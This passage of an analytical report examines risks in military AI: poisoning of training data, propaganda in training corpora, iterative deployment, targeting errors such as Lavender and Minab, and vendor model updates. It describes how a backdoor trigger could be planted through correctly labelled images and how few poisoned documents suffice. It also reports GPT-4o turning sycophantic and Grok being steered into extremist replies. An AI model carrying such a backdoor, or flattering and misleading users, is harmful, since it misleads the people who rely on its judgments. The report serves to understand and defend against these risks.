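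*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticised the audit for using obscure questions and for counting answers that mentioned a claim in order to debunk it. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. Almost all of these citations were in answers to narrow questions about topics reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into "data voids", where only poor sources are available, and that there was little sign of deliberate manipulation.

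The choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, tested two newer models only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. About 70% of their answers on contested points repeated contested or false claims from pro-Kremlin sites. So the risk is fairly low for a typical user asking about the news but much higher for someone asking about an obscure place. An intelligence analyst often faces the higher risk, since independent reporters can rarely reach a front line. It matters little to the analyst whether Russia filled the gap in coverage on purpose or was simply the only one writing about the topic.

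However, these audits mostly measure what chatbots look up and reveal little about what they learned in training. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a NATO-accredited centre's study of Latvia's 2026 election, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. The assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The study attributed these citations mainly to the way the assistants search. A supplier can quickly block a bad site from its search results, but removing what a model has learned usually means retraining it. On a closed classified network, where a model presumably can't search the public web, only what it learned in training would matter.

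*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence on training. The researchers found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training set matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then trained an older open model further on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Human raters also compared commercial models' answers about China's government in Chinese and in English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75% of comparisons. Other causes could explain part of that gap, and the researchers wrote for Good Authority, a political science site, that none of their studies proved the paper's claim by itself. The work shows that published propaganda can shift a model, but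 it doesn't prove that a state has set out to do so, and most of the propaganda was meant for Chinese readers.

The risk varies widely by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts pages from state-funded and state-run news outlets, including the BBC, in data that developers use for training. Of the English pages in this group, the share from outlets under state editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharp rise late in that period came largely because independent publishers began to block crawlers. The whole group still made up only 0.19% of English pages. It made up 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and in both languages more than half of those pages came from state-controlled outlets. A military that uses a general model to read a less common language may therefore depend heavily on text from the government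 it is watching.

Developers can filter such text out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. They knew of no earlier developers who had done this.

### Scenes, sensors and labels

Armies also train models on their own data, which few outsiders can edit. But the opponent already supplies much of the content, since the enemy chose where to park any launcher that appears in a photograph.

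An opponent could paint the same mark on the roofs of its buses for several months. Analysts on the other side would correctly label them as buses, and a model trained on those images could learn to associate the mark with buses. The opponent could then paint the mark on its launchers so that the model mistakes them for buses. This would be a backdoor planted without touching a file, and every label in the training set would be correct. The radar networks learned to recognise the ground around a vehicle without anyone planning it, so a planned association could plausibly work too. An analyst may notice the mark, however, and the results for text don't show how many marked buses the opponent would need. But fast local retraining, which helped Maven so much in 2017, would give the opponent more chances to try.

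A captured sensor creates a different problem. If a ground camera keeps transmitting after the enemy finds it, the enemy can stage scenes in front of it, and the pictures will still carry the right serial number and a valid signature. An army can reduce this risk by not training on data from any sensor it has lost contact with or can't check against a second source.

Labelling takes many people, so it often goes to contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied this route less than the public web. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, one dishonest labeller among hundreds could poison enough of them. Giving some images to two people who don't know each other, and mixing in images with known answers, would catch careless labelling. These checks would catch a dishonest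 labeller only if the few images with the trigger happened to be among those checked.

### What the absence of a known case shows

No poisoned military model is publicly known, so some readers may reasonably conclude that the danger is mostly academic. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks in two of the image datasets by searching for web addresses that had changed both owner and pictures. They found no sign of malice. The closest match belonged to a speculator whose site returned advertisements. This evidence is useful but covers only two civilian datasets and one method of attack.

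How much the absence of reported attacks should lower suspicion depends on how likely an attack would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an opponent has poisoned a given model. If nine in ten such attacks would have become public by now, the absence of a report should lower the estimate to about 1%. Crude poisoning that damages accuracy would probably become public about this often. If only one in twenty would have become public, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. A backdoor that an opponent is saving for a war is in this second group, because it causes no failures until then, and an army that discovered it would have good reason to keep it secret.

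There are other reasons to think such attacks are uncommon. The attacker has to act months or years ahead, guess which data a developer will use, and hope that the effect survives filtering and fine-tuning. Tyres and wooden decoys work sooner and cost less. But an attacker who has poisoned data on the public web can test the trigger on the commercial version of the model, which removes some of the guesswork. The lack of reported attacks is a good reason to spend more on defending against decoys than against poisoning, but it doesn't justify accepting a model without asking where its data came from.

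### Checking where data came from

The main official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with other American agencies and their British, Australian and New Zealand counterparts. It recommends that organisations record the origin of their data and every later change, sign new versions digitally, and compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also recommends that buyers of a finished model ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material.

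Hashes work very well against the lapsed-address attack, because a replaced picture no longer matches its recorded hash. However, they also reject harmless changes. When Carlini and colleagues checked an image dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would have rejected most of the surviving pictures, largely because websites had resized or re-saved them.

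A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, and a signature shows who vouched for the file. Neither shows that the content was trustworthy in the first place. The marked buses would pass both checks, as would a propaganda article from the site that first published it. For web crawls, where there is no trusted original to compare against, NSA suggests relying on material that appears on many different sites. That works against a lone attacker but much less well against Pravda, which, as the TildeOpen team notes, runs more than 190 sites.

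Some of the advice is also unreliable. NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were about equally effective regardless of how much clean text surrounded them, although further training on clean data afterwards weakened the attack somewhat. NSA also suggests that a sudden change in performance points to an attack and a gradual one to ordinary drift. But a backdoor may cause no change until the opponent uses it, and if the opponent painted buses over several months, the gradual effect would look like drift.

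NSA calls the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use them. The Pentagon can follow that advice for a vehicle detector it trains itself, but not easily for a commercial language model, which depends on crawled text and whose training data the customer normally never sees. For such a model, it has to rely on the developer's certificate, which covers only the compromised data that the developer knows about. If someone later discovers a poisoned source, good records still let the developer work out which models trained on it and warn the customers who use them.

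## Learning from failure in use

A developer that finds a poisoned source after release, retrains its model and warns its customers is treating the poison like any other software fault. Companies expect to find many faults after release. In this approach, called iterative failure, developers release a system expecting it to fail in use and plan to correct it based on those failures.

Iterative failure differs from accepting a known residual risk. An army that knows from tests that 2% of its shells fail to explode may fire them anyway because 98% is good enough, and it doesn't have to learn anything from the duds. With iterative failure, the developer doesn't yet know the failure rate, or knows that it is too high, and counts on corrections to bring it down. Only what people learn from the early failures can justify them. If nobody records the failures, users bear a risk that nobody has measured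 or agreed to.

### The commercial case for early release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company gave the usual reason for this, that laboratory tests cannot anticipate every use, and added that gradual release gives society time to adjust.

Google's engineers turned a similar idea into a rule, which they described in their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A team decides how often its service has to work, say 99.9% of the time. That allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month, which the team treats as its error budget. The team can release new features and risk breaking something until the budget is used up, and then it stops releasing and works on reliability. The book calls perfect reliability the wrong target for almost everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

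Some writers on military software also favour learning from users early. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents become more likely when operators give no feedback until final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. The Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels 2026), which several technology companies helped to fund, draws on the experience of John Deere and Tesla to recommend faster feedback between soldiers and industry. But much of this feedback can come from exercises, where a wrong identification rarely kills anyone.

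Learning from failures in real use needs four premises:

1. Each failure has a limited cost, which the people affected can bear.
2. Someone notices most of the failures.
3. Someone can undo their effects.
4. A lesson stays valid long enough to use.

The invented court case met all four conditions. The lawyer could replace the citation, and the lawyer's report of the error stayed useful because the model would have kept inventing cases until the company corrected it.

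### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. Patriot is a missile defence system whose software classifies the objects on its radar and can run an engagement largely automatically. According to a British accident summary quoted in The Register (2004), the battery that shot down the Tornado had mistaken it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

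The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. With two shootdowns, the batteries avoided downing friendly aircraft on 99.995% of flights by this crude measure. An error budget of 0.1%, which would be generous for a website, would have allowed 41 shootdowns. That would have been absurd here, because each failure killed people and nobody could reverse it.

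The same batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. A government might reasonably accept some residual risk to its own aircraft in return for that protection, but someone would first have to estimate the risk and compare it with the benefit.

The shootdowns were a poor way to learn. The radio system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had already performed poorly in many exercises, so the military had known about the problem for years, with almost no harm done. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. The F/A-18 was shot down on 2 April, ten days after the Tornado, so even a loss that everyone knew about didn't prevent the next one. Investigators could question the crews and had a complete list of friendly flights, but the board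 found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

CNAS (2017) attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures, in its introduction to a report by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades. The board wrote that operators had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. Neither shootdown involved machine learning. The board does not attribute either to Iraqi deception, so they are evidence about high-stakes use but not about adversaries.

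### Lavender and the number of errors

Israel's Lavender system raises the same problem on a much larger scale, if the reporting is right. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, which Kane and Chaudhry summarise, Lavender flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that it was wrong about 10% of the time, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. One Israeli intelligence source, quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), said he had added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval".

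The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. The figures come from anonymous officers, and the military did not necessarily strike everyone Lavender flagged. If both figures are correct, though, Lavender wrongly flagged about 3,700 people.

The account also doesn't describe iterative failure. If officers believed the error rate was 10% and kept using the system, they accepted a known residual risk. Nothing in the reporting suggests they expected early errors to make later ones rarer.

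If a system nominates 1,000 targets a day and 10% are wrong, 100 nominations a day are wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each nomination can check all 1,000 in under six hours, but if the reviewer catches half of the errors, 50 wrong targets a day remain. This calculation is illustrative and isn't an estimate for Lavender or Maven, because its inputs come from different systems and different wars.

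A fixed error rate becomes more dangerous as targeting speeds up. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. At the same error rate, a tenfold increase in targets also means ten times as many wrong ones, so the military would have to cut the rate by nine-tenths to keep the number of wrong targets the same. An error budget set as a percentage doesn't prevent this increase, because the number of errors it allows grows with the number of targets. A budget based on 99.9% accuracy would have allowed 13 wrong targets among the campaign's 13,000.

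### Why strikes often leave no record of the truth

A web company logs every request, so its engineers can usually see within minutes that a service is failing. A military strike, by contrast, often destroys the evidence that would show whether it was a mistake. The building is gone, the dead may be impossible to identify, and the attacker usually can't send anyone to inspect the site, so analysts have to judge the result from much the same kind of imagery that led to the strike.

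The usual US battle damage assessment begins with two stages that check basic things such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A missile that lands precisely on a wrongly chosen building passes those checks.

An opponent can make failures even harder to notice. An army that sets out wooden decoy launchers wants the other side to believe it has destroyed real ones, so it has good reason to leave convincing wreckage.

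If an army discovers only a share $d$ of failures, and each failure is equally likely to be discovered, there will have been $1/d$ failures on average by the time it discovers the first. If $d$ is one in twenty, that is 20 failures. A true error rate of 10% would also appear as 0.5% in the records, and the people reading them might conclude that the system was doing very well.

Even a failure that the military acknowledges may not help the developer. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Schuyler Moore, a Central Command official, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.

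When Airwars asked about the strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was involved, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Unless assessments examine it, nobody can tell whether a death calls for a change to the software. Such a change also could not undo this death. The family received a letter of condolence almost a year later and, according to al-Rawi's brother, no compensation.

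There is no public record of Maven's accuracy in the Iran campaign, and Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside the programme can say how many of its identifications were correct. A classified count may exist, but a reliable one would require someone to establish what had stood at thousands of sites before they were bombed.

### The school in Minab

The evidence still points mostly to outdated records as the cause of the strike on the girls' school in Minab, so the strike is not clearly an AI failure from which the Pentagon should have learned. Later reporting suggests that the records stayed outdated because the military's databases were not connected.

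In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the school site in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask why the school had stayed on the target list for years after this warning.

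Cohen's sources also say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this to move quickly at the start of the war.

Former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the compound in Minab had probably been on a list that people had built up over decades. Their account doesn't completely settle AI's role. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and that a person had made the final decision, though this was his own assessment (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

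The aftermath shows how slowly lessons can spread, whatever caused the strike. The military had good evidence of its own responsibility within a week. But most of the dead were children, and a strike on a wrongly chosen warehouse would have attracted far less attention.

By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes. A US official replied that an independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the inquiry had taken so long because the failures went back years. That may be a fair explanation of the delay, but many of the people choosing targets still went more than four months without the lessons.

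By September, the military and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven so that it could recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a second-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still could not correct the official databases itself. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict demands this kind of learning and reform. The analyst's note had contained much the same lesson seven years earlier, before anyone died.

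### Ukraine's cheap drones

Ukraine's drone war is the best evidence that learning from failure can work against a determined opponent. Ukrainian units lose huge numbers of drones, but they learn from the losses and improve, even though Russia jams the drones' radio links, hides its vehicles and copies Ukrainian designs.

Most of these are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video link and usually crashes into the target. A basic one costs a few hundred dollars. Jamming often cuts the link in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. Ukrainian companies therefore build small modules, with a chip and sometimes a camera, that can track the chosen target and steer the drone to it without the pilot.

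CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports the results.

| | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Drones needed per target | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 |

The two rows are fairly consistent. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a unit needs an average of $1/p$ drones per success, which is 5 to 10 at the lower rates and about 1.3 to 1.4 at the higher ones. At an illustrative $500 a drone, eight or nine drones cost about $4,000 to $4,500. Two guided drones would still be cheaper if each module added $1,000.

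The percentages come from a study based on interviews with officers, officials and manufacturers, not a controlled trial, and manufacturers benefit from high numbers. CSIS describes the gain as three- to fourfold, although its ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. A "success" can also mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. Even if the figures are considerably exaggerated, there was probably a real improvement.

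Ukraine was also willing to buy AI-guided drones in much larger numbers. In 2024 it bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, or 0.5% of the nearly 2 million built. The study's author estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases, which Breaking Defense (2025) put at about a million drones.

All four premises hold reasonably well here. A miss usually wastes a drone and perhaps an opportunity. The unit can often tell from the pilot or a second drone whether the vehicle is burning, and send another drone if it isn't. Developers train small models on small datasets, so they can retrain them quickly when Russian tactics change. Accounts from the front commonly describe software changes within weeks, whereas conventional weapons programmes take years. That speed is necessary because, according to CSIS, an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks.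 Encrypting the software helps developers keep a lesson secret for longer.

Frequent failures also make learning faster. A unit that flies 100 guided drones a week and normally hits with 75 will know within a week if a new jammer has cut that to 50, since chance would rarely move the total by more than about nine. Investigators have far less to work with when a fault causes one wrong strike a month, and each example does much more harm.

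The case for learning from failure in war is therefore strong, even against an opponent. But Ukrainian developers are mostly using this approach to improve a drone's ability to reach a target that a person has already chosen. CSIS reports that people still make the decisions to attack. Choosing targets automatically is harder. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. CSIS is more optimistic. It says the software counters camouflage and decoys that can fool the eye, but that the models need constant new data as the enemy's methods improve.

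The price of the drone is also a poor measure of some failures. A miss wastes only a few hundred dollars of hardware, but if the guidance slips from a truck to the ambulance beside it, the drone's low price does nothing to limit the harm.

Lessons from one front may also do harm elsewhere. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeatedly tuning a model for one narrow setting can make it worse in others, even some covered by its original training, and that such failures can be hard to detect. This matters little for Ukraine, which is fighting one enemy on mostly familiar ground. It would matter more for an army that bought the same software for use in a jungle or a crowded foreign city.

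### When moving slowly is the greater risk

The Pentagon's leaders want to learn about as fast as Ukraine does. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) described military AI as a race that the faster learner will win. The memorandum's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It called for projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement", with feedback from operators in days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". It also listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to fielding AI quickly, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

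Delay does have a cost, and people who ask for more testing sometimes ignore it. Soldiers who wait for a better missile warning system may die from missiles that it would have detected. Suppose that being without a system costs $b$ lives a day, and that $t$ days of further testing would prevent $h$ deaths a day from its errors over the next $D$ days of use. The testing is worth the wait if

$$hD > bt$$

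Two weeks of testing before a 38-day campaign would be worth the wait only if the deaths it prevented each day exceeded about 37% of the lives that the system saves each day. That condition could be hard to meet in the middle of a war. Before a war, $b$ is close to zero for a targeting system, so almost any useful test is worth the wait. War may come without warning, which is a good reason to test early and keep a usable version ready. But a government that picks the date of its first strike, as the United States did in February, can finish its tests before then.

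The formula includes only deaths, and nobody knows $h$ in advance. The weight the argument deserves therefore depends on the four premises, which vary greatly from use to use.

| Use | Cost of a failure | Do people notice? | Can they undo it? | How long does the lesson last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel forms and routine drafts | Some wasted work | Usually | Usually | Until the task changes |
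| Steering a drone to a chosen target | Usually a cheap drone | Often | By sending another | Perhaps weeks |
| Missile defence | Friendly aircrew, or people under attack | Usually | No | Often years |
| Choosing people or buildings to strike | Wrongful deaths | Often not | No | Until the enemy adapts |

The strategy's argument holds for most office work and for much of what Ukraine does with drones. In missile defence, it can justify fielding an imperfect system during an attack, but only if commanders know about the remaining risk and limit it. After 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators, which reduce the harm without waiting for perfect software. The argument is weakest for choosing what to strike, because the military may not notice the failures it is supposed to learn from.

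The strategy also does too little to help people notice failures. It requires measurements of how fast units deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects missions. Measurements of mission effects could include wrong targets, and classified annexes may go further, but nothing in the public text requires anyone to count errors. The Pentagon has also cut the staff who might count them. Kane and Chaudhry report that it roughly halved its operational testing office in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The department also missed its July 2026 deadline for showing the first results of the strategy's main projects.

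Checking target lists for errors is one use close to targeting that may still justify fast deployment. Experts quoted by The Decoder suggest automatically comparing the lists with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. Albergotti likewise thinks that AI, or even a simple internet search, could have prevented the strike in Minab. A false alarm takes an analyst some time, and a missed warning leaves the list no worse than before, provided reviewers don't become less careful because they trust the software. An opponent could respond by listing a missile depot as a school on a public map, which is a reason to have a person check the conflict against other intelligence rather than let the software remove the target.

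## When the vendor changes the model

When a company learns from a failure, its customers benefit only once it changes the product. In a vendor-managed update, the vendor decides what to change in the model or the software around it, and when to do so. The third commercial assumption is that customers can leave these decisions to the vendor because each update will keep their system at least as fit for its task as before.

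### What a supplier can change

A supplier can alter a language model's answers in at least four ways:

- It can retrain or replace the model, which changes the weights, the adjustable numbers set in training.
- It can rewrite the model's standing instructions, known as the system prompt.
- It can adjust the safety filters.
- It can alter the serving software, which runs the model, picks each word from the likely candidates and shares requests out among computers.

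Suppliers often don't document changes to the serving software. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of detecting suppliers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, points out that honest suppliers alter outputs too, for instance by changing how randomly the model chooses each word. A customer can therefore get different answers even though the model's name and weights are the same.

Most customers would not find out that a vendor had changed its model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that updates go largely unmonitored because existing checks cost too much to repeat often. Their own check costs about a thousandth as much. It asks the model for a single word fragment and compares the probabilities behind that choice with earlier ones. This detected a change as small as one step of further training. The check works only if the vendor reveals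 those probabilities, and it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

### The case for the newest version

A supplier sees failures from millions of users, while any one customer sees only a few. The supplier can fix each fault once and send the fix to everyone, so the newest version should have the fewest known faults. The Department of War relied on similar reasoning in its January strategy, which describes frontier models as "becoming smarter and more robust every day" and rules out working with models that are months or years old.

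The argument is especially strong for security software. If criminals try a new technique on one customer, the supplier can protect all the others the same day. The argument also usually holds for average performance, since new models mostly score higher than old ones.

But a customer who has tested the old version needs a further premise, that the update does not damage what the customer has already checked. Suppose the old version gets a share $a$ of cases right. If the update breaks a share $n$ of those and repairs a share $g$ of the rest, the new accuracy is

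$$a(1-n) + (1-a)g$$

If a model is right 90% of the time and an update breaks 3% of its right answers but fixes half of its wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 92.3%. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would not know that the update had broken anything.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured this by asking successive versions of small open models the same questions. The table gives their results for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, both from the Chinese company Alibaba.

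| Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| School mathematics | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Harder mathematics | +7.5 points | 5.2% |
| Short computer programs | +2.8 points | 13.5% |

The multiple-choice figure is less alarming than it looks because some of the older model's right answers were probably guesses. It was right only about 42% of the time, and the models had to answer without working through the question. The school mathematics test is closer to the case of a product that already works, since the older model got 91% of those questions right. The update turned far fewer right answers wrong on that test. Commercial models are much larger than the 7 to 8 billion parameter models tested here, and may lose even fewer right answers.

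But even 2.6% is a lot when the threshold is strict. An army that checked 300 cases and found no errors could claim a failure rate below 1%. An update that broke 2.6% of right answers would introduce about eight errors into those 300 cases.

An update also changes which answers the model gets wrong. Analysts who work with a model every day learn which of its answers to double-check. After an update, some of the wrong answers will be of a kind they have learned to trust, so the analysts and the model together may do worse for a while even if the model alone does better.

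### Different behaviour under the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of changing model behaviour, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 by asking whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

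The result suggests that instructions which work on one version of a model can stop working on the next. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 became worse at mathematics. The prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step, which the March version did and the June version mostly didn't. The June version also called nearly every number composite (not prime). Half of the test numbers were composite, and if all of them had been, it would have looked almost perfect. Developers could have stayed with the March version, because OpenAI offered them both dated versions at the time.

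Some model names do not refer to a fixed version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured how often chatbots flatter users or push back in long conversations. It compared its October tests of ChatGPT-5 with another benchmark's August results for the same model name, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Different people ran the two sets of tests, which could explain part of the change. But GPT-4o behaved about the same in both, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain all of it.

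Some apparent changes are only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 study the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. It also notes that none of the studies it reviews, including those two, reports the smallest change it could reliably detect.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots for a month in late 2026. Most of their scores drifted only slightly after the first day. Mistral was the exception. Its average drift on one set of questions rose from 0.67 points to about 1.0, mostly because of a single change to its system mid-month. If most changes are sudden like this one, a customer can retest after each change instead of every day, but only if the supplier announces them.

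### Four updates that went wrong

Two of these incidents involved chatbots. The other two involved ordinary software, but they show how a supplier's update can disable services that other organisations depend on, including an army at war.

| Service | What the supplier changed | Duration | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | The model's training, with several changes at once | About five days from first release to full withdrawal | About 500 million active users |
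| Grok on X, July 2025 | Code that brought back old instructions | 16 hours | Public replies on X, number unknown |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A data file for security software | 78 minutes until withdrawal, then days of repairs | About 8.5 million Windows machines |
| Starlink, July 2025 | Reportedly, software on the ground | About 2.5 hours | Worldwide, with over 6 million customers |

The ChatGPT update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

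OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The figure of 500 million users comes from Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), but some of them may not have used the faulty version.

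This kind of fault could matter in a military headquarters. A model that had become too agreeable might still identify every vehicle correctly but also describe a weak theory about an enemy unit as convincing, and a commander might well give that answer a thumbs-up.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to echo extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI switched it off. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a change to upstream code that accidentally restored old instructions. These told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

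That explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Either way, the update made it easier for strangers to steer Grok by writing posts for it to read. An army that used a model to read intercepted messages would be exposed to the same kind of fault, although a government version might not share the X chatbot's code.

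CrowdStrike's security software checks each computer for signs of an attack. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first rules all accepted any value in the last field. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed the missing value. The program tried to find it by reading memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed.

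Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines were affected, less than 1% of the total. But TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that these included machines at airlines, hospitals and government agencies. Withdrawing the file did not restore machines that had already crashed, and the number of Windows systems online with the software did not return to roughly 99% of its usual level until about 29 July.

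Some customers had tried to protect themselves by staying one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) confirms that they could do this for the main program. The faulty file came through a separate channel for urgent updates, which they couldn't control.

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, failed worldwide on 24 July 2025. *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, ruled out broken satellites because the outage hit every region at once and lasted longer than one orbit. ISPreview (2025), a British broadband news site, cites a message to resellers that traced the outage to an upgrade of computers on the ground.

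Ukrainian units rely heavily on Starlink. During a global outage, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had flown combat missions without video (Hunder, 2025, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*). Ukrainian officials say that Russian troops also use Starlink widely, so the outage may have hurt both sides. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Russia caused the outage or shows whether Russia gained from it.

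The four incidents can't establish how often updates go wrong, because successful updates don't make the news. These failures were also unusually easy to notice, and the suppliers knew about the crashes, the dead connections, the praise for Hitler and the flattery within hours or days. An update that made a targeting aid slightly more likely to rank a warehouse above a missile depot might stay in use for much longer than five days.

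### Thirty days to deploy, eighteen months to approve

The January strategy orders the Pentagon to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". According to Kane and Chaudhry, a presidential memorandum in June also required deployment within a month. An unnamed official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*).

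An authority to operate takes far longer. Kane and Chaudhry say a single approval takes 12 to 18 months, and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported an approval in under six months. Branches of the military are supposed to accept each other's approvals, but they often repeat the whole review. If a supplier releases a major version every three months, it will release four to six while officials review one. The four-day figure presumably means that staff added Gemini to a system that already had approval, though the article doesn't explain.

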